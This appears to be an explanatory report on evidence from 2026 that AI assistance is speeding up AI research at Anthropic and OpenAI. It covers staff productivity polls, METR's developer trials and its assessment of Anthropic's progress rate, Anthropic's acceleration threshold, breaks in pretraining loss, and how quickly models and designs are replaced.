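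The extra code also has to be checked, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude now reviews every proposed change as well. When Anthropic tested this on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's chatbot website.

### What "four times as productive" means

The fourfold estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was the median answer in a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

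Anthropic gave few details of the survey when it first published the result in April. Redwood Research objected that, without more detail, "four times" could mean several very different things.

| Possible meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Without AI, staff would have to do everything four times as fast to be as useful | This is the labour speed-up, and the largest gain of the four |
| Without AI, the company would need four times as many similar staff | This is a much smaller gain, because more people cannot simply replace faster people |
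| Without AI, last week's work would have taken four weeks | The figure includes minor work that people do only because AI makes it cheap |
| AI does three quarters of the work | The figure leaves out the time people spend instructing AI and checking its work |

Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish an important experiment and many small analyses in a 40-hour week. Without AI, the experiment would have taken 20 hours and the analyses 140, four times as long in total. But without AI, the researcher would have done only the experiment and the most valuable 20 hours of analyses. If that work is worth far more than the remaining analyses, AI has much less than quadrupled the value of the week.

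Anthropic later explained that the poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes some minor work, but respondents still had to imagine how a week without AI would have gone.

Redwood Research's own guess in April was that AI was speeding up labour by a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It believed that well-informed Anthropic employees also thought the true figure was closer to 1.5 than to 4. Under Redwood's formula for converting labour into progress, a factor of 1.55 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Redwood said its guess was imprecise and that it had low confidence in it. It also argued that if the speed-up really were fourfold, that would be a reason to expect fully automated AI research much sooner.

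In May, METR (2026) considered a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

By October, staff estimates had risen to about 12. The estimates came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The rise from 4 to 12 suggests that staff found the newer models much more useful, but it does not show that the benefit tripled, because the two polls used different methods.

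### Controlled trials

A trial can avoid these problems by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI. In the first half of 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The trial also showed that developers' own estimates of the effect could be quite unreliable.

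The 19% figure is out of date because the AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
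| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% time saving means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both intervals in the second trial include zero effect. However, METR believes the true benefit was probably larger than measured, because AI had become useful enough to distort the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

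A few such omissions can hide much of the benefit. Suppose AI shortens nine of a developer's tasks from 10 hours each to 9, and a tenth task from 20 hours to 2. The total falls from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

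METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, or assigning everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how quickly programmers finish tasks, not how much faster AI progresses.

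### Research tasks that AI completes alone

Anthropic tracks how often Claude succeeds at its staff's coding tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one case, Claude took about two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, work that would normally take two to three days.

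The effect on a researcher's speed depends on how long it takes to brief the agent and check its work. Suppose each task would take a person three hours, briefing and checking take half an hour, and the person has to do every failed task from scratch. If the agent succeeded at 26% of tasks, the average task would take 2.7 hours of human time, making the researcher only 1.1 times as fast. At 76%, it would take 1.2 hours, making the researcher about 2.5 times as fast. Both speedups would be larger if failed attempts produced something the researcher could use.

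Staff also choose which tasks to give Claude. The real improvement was larger than measured if they gave it harder tasks in May than six months earlier, and smaller if they had learned to avoid tasks it usually fails. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may have counted some failed sessions as successes.

Anthropic also tests every new Claude model on the narrower task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task suits AI very well because the goal is fixed and the computer can check every attempt. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was and does not mean that real training has become 52 times as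 fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they could close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute, after two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

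Choosing a direction is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had made a poor decision, and had several models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's decision 64% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 51% in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong decision, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten is poor, these rates imply that a model's suggestion would improve on the researcher's choice about a quarter of the time overall.

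These figures are better evidence about current research than the developer trials because they cover recent models and actual work at AI companies. But they don't measure the effect on a company as a whole.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One direct way to look for that effect is to check whether a company's models have started improving faster. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work.

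METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR had scores for both public and unreleased models, and knew when each unreleased model became available to most employees. Public releases alone can be misleading, because a company may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.

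Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at the earlier rate.

That interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The result also depends on how METR assumes difficulty is spread across the test tasks. Suppose one model solves 60% of them and the next solves 80%. That could be a small improvement if the extra tasks were slightly harder, or a large one if they were much harder. Under different assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

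The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's own pace.

METR's final judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion.

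Part of the increase may be a return to Anthropic's normal pace, if its progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. Scores on many of the tests are also close to the maximum, so the tests are becoming less useful for measuring further gains. Faster progress on tasks with clear answers may not mean equally fast progress on open-ended work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives the following results for METR's other estimates.

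| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Pace from AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Overall judgement | About 2 | About 1.8 |

The 80% is a subjective estimate that METR called substantially uncertain. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. Experiment compute may also have grown faster, as Tadepalli argues. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

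In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. This would speed up progress even if AI produced no good ideas itself, as long as the company had enough chips to run the extra experiments.

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and important intermediate measurements. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

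The secrecy makes some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. METR published its range of estimates from the AECI, so readers can see that they all point to some acceleration. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% attributed to AI, and for its conclusion, reported by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR wrote that even with the full evidence, its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

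Bot Mutiny also notes possible pressures on METR. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR could also lose future access to AI companies if it criticises redactions. Neither is a clear reason to think the estimate is too high or too low, but independent checks by other organisations would make the estimate more convincing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

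### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

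Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa describes a private version of the same risk report that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

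The public statement was therefore defensible but gave a misleading impression of how close Anthropic was to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models available on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic wrote, in a document filed before it sold shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it. But METR compared recent progress with the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. For example, if an index rose by an average of 10 points a year but by 13 a year in its fastest sustained period, a rise of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times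 the average rate but only about 1.5 times the fastest. METR's published figures make it plausible, but not certain, that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's April estimate of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress appears to have been much too high. It estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times as large as the one it observed, which would be about 40-fold given the fourfold gain staff reported. Redwood Research estimated that a fivefold labour speed-up or so would be enough. By October, staff were reporting a gain of about 12-fold, and METR judged that progress had roughly doubled.

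Redwood Research's forecast of the actual speed-up has held up less well. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That is close to METR's lowest estimates and well below its central one.

### What the measures agree on

AI's contribution has grown quickly by several different measures. METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, but the ten developers who also took part in the later trial saved time with it. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months. Code per engineer rose steeply at Anthropic, and its models' scores then began to rise faster. No single result is decisive, but a mistake in one of them would not explain the others.

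They also agree that AI speeds up narrow tasks much more than whole projects, and whole projects more than the company's overall progress.

| What became faster at Anthropic | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Optimising a small training program, April 2026 | 52 |
| Staff members' own work, October 2026 | 12 |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Overall capability progress, October 2026 | About 2 |

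The figures of 12 and 2 are compatible because, by the formulas for combining labour and compute, a twelvefold labour speed-up would make overall progress roughly two to three times as fast. The agreement is weaker than it looks, since the staff polls were so informal and most of the data come from one company. No outside evaluator has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google.

AI is still mainly speeding up research that people direct. Anthropic's staff told METR of early signs that AI could soon make important contributions on its own. But METR found that, as of October 2026, AI could not yet do so in the parts of model training that matter most.

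## Whether the 2026 data show a jump or a steeper trend

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. The extra progress could have come mostly from one exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, or from faster progress throughout the year. AI-assisted research, larger training runs or better use of reinforcement learning could produce either pattern, so knowing which one occurred would not reveal the cause.

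### How far Mythos Preview stood above the trend

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, redraws METR's chart of AECI scores in several ways. The recent trend is about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, so Anthropic gained about 14 extra points in a year, equal to about eleven months of progress at the old rate. Even if Mythos Preview accounted for all 14 points, the jump would be much smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found in other technologies.

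The simplest explanation is that Mythos models are larger than Opus models, which had been Anthropic's largest. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests that it was about five times as large. An unusually large training run lets a company reach new abilities sooner, but no company can make its models five times larger every few months.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that this may rule out compute as the cause of a steeper trend but not of a single jump. If Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the long-run trend implied, the next Opus models must have used much less than the trend implied, and Mythos Preview looks exceptional partly because it is being compared with these smaller models.

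AI-assisted research is a weaker explanation for this jump. Anthropic's staff could not have used Mythos Preview to plan its own training, so any AI help must have come from earlier models. dprkay guesses that a better pretraining method takes three to six months to show up in a finished model. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, which left barely enough time for it to contribute much.

Tuning to benchmarks could also have raised the score. Developers train models on tasks that resemble popular tests, and test-makers write new tests in response to the latest models. Every developer does some tuning, so it would explain a jump only if Anthropic did much more of it for Mythos Preview than for the models before and after. The remaining possibilities are that Anthropic, which had lagged on the ECI, caught up, or that one score came out too high.

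### Why a lone jump does not fit

After a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate. The table compares three explanations for the same yearly gain, using round numbers close to those on METR's chart. The old trend is 16 points a year, and the exceptional model arrives after six months.

| Account | Gain just before the model | Just after | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
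| Jump of 14 points, old slope | 8 | 22 | 30 | 38 |
| Jump of 9 points, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 8 | 17 | 30 | 43 |
| Slope 1.9 times as steep from the start, no jump | 15 | 15 | 30 | 46 |

All three accounts reach 30 points after a year, but by different paths. In the six months after the exceptional model, the index gains only 8 points on the first account, compared with 13 and 15 on the others. Anthropic's unreleased models help distinguish these paths. METR used the later internal models to argue against a lone jump, and dprkay finds that the Mythos models have been improving by 27 to 29 points a year, far above the old rate.

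The other two accounts are much harder to tell apart. dprkay fitted a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which matched the scores well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give staff time to use the model, raised that ratio to 1.69. In the table, the second and third accounts are 2 points apart just after the exceptional model and 3 points apart a year later, about the margin of error of a single score. The best evidence against the third account would be models from just before Mythos Preview that were still on the old trend, but there are few of those.

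The estimated trend also depends on which models are included. Opus models alone have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the larger Mythos models, so an estimate based only on Opus scores would overstate how quickly Anthropic's best models are improving. Both trends can't continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up by learning from Mythos outputs, though this explains only part of the pattern.

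dprkay concludes that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached about twice that rate only recently. This is an informal reading of a few noisy scores, but it fits them at least as well as a single bend in October 2025. It would also mean that progress was still accelerating when METR finished its assessment.

### Reinforcement learning as the cause

A steeper slope could have little to do with AI-driven research. The blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* by looking at each company's public ECI scores separately. The slope of the best scores overall roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then held the lead. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

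Each company therefore sped up once. The best scores are not rising four times as fast as before 2024, as they would be if large-scale reinforcement learning had doubled the pace and AI-assisted research had then doubled it again. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of that year were too weak.

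This would also explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Its baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI's models had already sped up during that time. However, the estimate would also have fallen if Anthropic had gained more from AI assistance than its rivals.

OpenAI's records of its own research are evidence against METR's explanation that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so OpenAI's researchers should be getting a similar benefit. Those researchers' use of AI and code output rose steeply after July 2026, but the number of experiments per researcher grew far less, as Naam's figures also showed. This evidence is only indirect, because the experiments may have become better.

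METR's case for crediting AI is that training compute did not grow faster, staff were using AI far more, and researchers described trying ideas they would once have skipped. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

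METR's point about compute does not rule out reinforcement learning as an explanation. A company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total, or use better training tasks at the same cost. But if reinforcement learning starts at 10% of training compute, its share can double only three times, to 80%. dprkay thinks the share may already be that high. After that point, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, unless its methods improve.

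METR and nostalgebraist could both be partly right. METR thought causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and its 80% figure is for the acceleration in October 2026. Reinforcement learning may have started the faster trend, and AI-assisted research may have kept it going as the early gains ran out. But OpenAI's trend stayed steep for well over a year after it accelerated, so a second cause isn't needed to explain one steep year at Anthropic. The public evidence supports some contribution from AI, but it doesn't support a share as precise as 80%, or perhaps as high.

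### Tests for acceleration on four measures

Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation of the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI tested the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, a combined mathematics score, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each candidate curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process, so a curve that bent only to match past scores would do badly.

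On the first three measures, a break at the arrival of reasoning models gave the best predictions, but the WeirdML index showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

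The WeirdML result is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also arrived along with longer reasoning and more computing power per answer, so the test can't separate their effects. And Epoch published the analysis in April 2026, when hardly any data existed on what followed Mythos Preview. The analysis shows that capabilities can accelerate without AI systems doing the research, but not why Anthropic's progress accelerated.

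### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss helps with this problem because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In the two-segment fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. Because loss is a logarithm, these rates mean that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it.

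Loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Several successive models contributed to the fall, so it looks much more like a steeper trend than a single jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports estimates that the new rate is four to ten times the old one, depending on how METR fits the trend.

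The early part of the curve is also unusual because loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to the level it had already reached with GPT-4.5.

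Measurement problems could have exaggerated the break. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces. If a passage is split into 90 pieces instead of 100 but is just as hard to predict overall, the loss per piece rises by 11%, which could hide real progress in the early years. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

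The test set also consists entirely of OpenAI's own code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expects some gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Training on more code would lower the loss on this test more than the loss on other text.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

A scaling law describes how loss falls as training compute grows. In its usual form,

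loss = floor + *A* / compute<sup>*α*</sup>

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because some text is unpredictable. *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. If the loss starts 0.5 above the floor and each tenfold increase removes 10% of what remains, the loss falls by 0.05, then 0.045, then about 0.04. The curve should therefore flatten when compute grows by a constant factor each year.

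Better methods work like extra compute, so the same reasoning applies to effective compute. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow at least ten-million-fold (10<sup>7</sup>) a year, which is not credible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to grow at least 17-fold (1.5<sup>7</sup>), which a company could plausibly achieve with much larger runs and several good improvements in method.

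The size of the break is therefore evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had been growing very slowly. Alternatively, a new method may have raised the scaling law's exponent *α*, so that each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger fraction of the loss above the floor. Such a method would be closer to the discoveries that people who expect sudden jumps have in mind. The published curve cannot show whether the exponent changed, because it plots loss against dates rather than compute.

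### A backlog of human research

Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that a backlog at OpenAI explains most of the break. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its pretraining problems, OpenAI could have applied two years of improvements by human researchers, then used its accumulated chips for several larger runs. This fits the dates, because Spud came five or six months before GPT-6.2 and the largest runs usually take three or four months.

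gw presents this as the default explanation for others to beat and does not claim that it is certainly true. Brockman's remark is also what a company might say to promote a new model. But the backlog fits the flat years before 2026 as well as the steep fall afterwards. Spread evenly over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the fitted decline averages only about 0.05 a year. OpenAI could have produced the same total fall with a steady pace of research if its results had reached finished models late.

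AI-made advances may explain the break, since it came as AI agents were becoming useful and agents are well suited to pretraining research, where loss gives a clear score. But the timing fits this explanation poorly, because the first models after the break must have come from research done mostly in 2025, while OpenAI's use of AI for coding grew fastest during 2026. Pachocki has also said that AI could bring a burst of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which suggests that he expects AI's largest contribution to come after the break.

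The backlog explains the start of the break better than AI does. AI may have contributed more to the later models, from GPT-6 onwards, and both causes could have worked together if agents helped staff implement old ideas quickly. But a backlog can only be used up once, so the backlog explanation will become much less plausible if loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027.

### Anthropic's loss curve

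Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented it as a response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so the two slopes aren't directly comparable.

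A weaker break at Anthropic fits the view that OpenAI was catching up, because Anthropic had no comparable pause to make up for. Anthropic's staff were also using AI heavily, so if AI-made advances had caused OpenAI's sevenfold change, Anthropic's curve should probably have bent sharply too.

The curve is also hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning explains everything at Anthropic. Kaplan says that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Techkoll reports his observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but hardly changed loss. If Anthropic's loss has been falling faster, its pretraining must also have improved. That would make nostalgebraist's explanation incomplete, but it would not show that METR's is correct. The improvement could have come from AI-assisted research, more staff, larger runs or better data.

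### Why capability indexes did not show the same break

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. If better prediction makes models more capable, a sevenfold change in how fast the loss improves should have had some visible effect on these indices. The MCI comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

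Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers proposed in a note of 5 December. A model's test scores depend on how well it predicts text and how well it uses extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before its answer. The indexes let models produce as much output as is useful, so a model can gain many points by reasoning better even if its loss, which measures its error in predicting text, barely changes. The researchers suggest that the balance between these two sources of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI.

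OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how large the second effect can be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning.

Suppose OpenAI's scores rose by 20 points a year before 2026, with 2 points from lower loss and 18 from better use of output. If loss then fell seven times as fast, lower loss would contribute 14 points a year. If the contribution from better use of output dropped to 6, the total would still be 20, and the index would follow a straight line even though both sources of progress had changed greatly.

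The second source need not have slowed so much. If lower loss had accounted for only 5% of earlier gains, a fall in loss seven times as fast would make total progress 1.3 times as fast with the second source unchanged, because 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 = 1.3. With only a few noisy scores, an acceleration that small could easily go unnoticed for most of a year. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. The calculation assumes that equal falls in loss always bring equal gains in score, which may not be true.

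Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a separate check. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov compared reasoning models with the same base-model loss. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores among open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web pages and other text. Improvements outside pretraining can therefore produce about half of the usual progress on their own, though Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

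METR's explanation is plausible but unproven, and it appeared in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. If the explanation is right, the ECI alone can't reliably show whether AI is speeding up pretraining research. OpenAI's pretraining could have sped up sharply without a visible bend in its ECI trend, and Anthropic's trend could have bent because of reinforcement learning.

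### Data that could separate the explanations

The remaining explanations predict different results for measurements that AI companies could make or already have.

| Measurement | Backlog and larger runs | More reinforcement learning | AI-assisted research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with training compute | Much of the fall comes from extra compute | No change | Each new model needs less compute for the same loss |
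| Test scores with a fixed limit on output | Rise as loss falls | Rise much less than scores without a limit | Rise if AI has improved pretraining |
| Progress over the next year | Slows once the backlog is gone | Slows once its share of compute stops growing | Stays fast or speeds up |
| Origin of the main improvements | Mostly human work from before 2026 | Mostly human work on training tasks and methods | Work that AI did or made practical |

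Raschka has asked for the first of these, a plot of OpenAI's loss against training compute. It would show whether the break required better methods or mainly bigger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic could also report their models' loss per character on the same text, so that differences in how the models split text into pieces wouldn't distort the comparison.

A company could learn more by training small and medium-sized models with its methods from 2024, 2025 and 2026, using the same amounts of compute for each. The gaps in performance between the models would show how fast the methods had improved and whether the newest methods followed a different scaling law. Repeating the comparison with and without reinforcement learning would show which stage of training had improved.

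None of this would show how much AI contributed. To measure that, companies would need a dated record of each important improvement, including who proposed it, who tested it and how long the work would have taken without AI. Some cases would still be hard to classify. If a researcher had an idea in 2024 but tested it only in 2026, when an agent could write the code in an hour, the improvement came from both the backlog and AI.

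## How quickly AI designs are replaced, and by what

The public record rarely shows who or what came up with an improvement, but it does show which parts of AI design change. Individual models change fastest, while training recipes change more slowly, usually one part at a time. The basic design underlying every recipe has for years been a Transformer that first learns to predict text.

### How quickly newer models take over

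Price is one measure of how quickly a model becomes outdated, since few customers will keep paying for it once a newer one gives the same results for a tenth of the cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

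The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other methods give very different rates of price decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected more than 21,000 posted prices and found that prices for a given quality only halved each year. One likely reason for the gap is that Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models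 write much more text for each task.

A falling price is weak evidence that the design has changed. Suppose a company halves its price by accepting a lower profit, then pays a third less for computing power, then replaces its model with one a quarter of the size, trained on the larger model's answers. Together these steps would cut the price 12-fold without changing the basic design.

Another measure is how long competitors take to catch up. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it, but the lag grows by a day every day until the next open release.

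Epoch AI estimates that the lag on the ECI has averaged 4 months since January 2026. The lag may be longer on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released.

These lags are weak evidence that no leading company was selling a model with a much better secret design. If one company needed only a thousandth of the usual training compute, competitors with fewer chips would struggle to stay within a few months of it. But competitors can train on a stronger model's answers, which lets them copy some of its abilities without knowing how it works.

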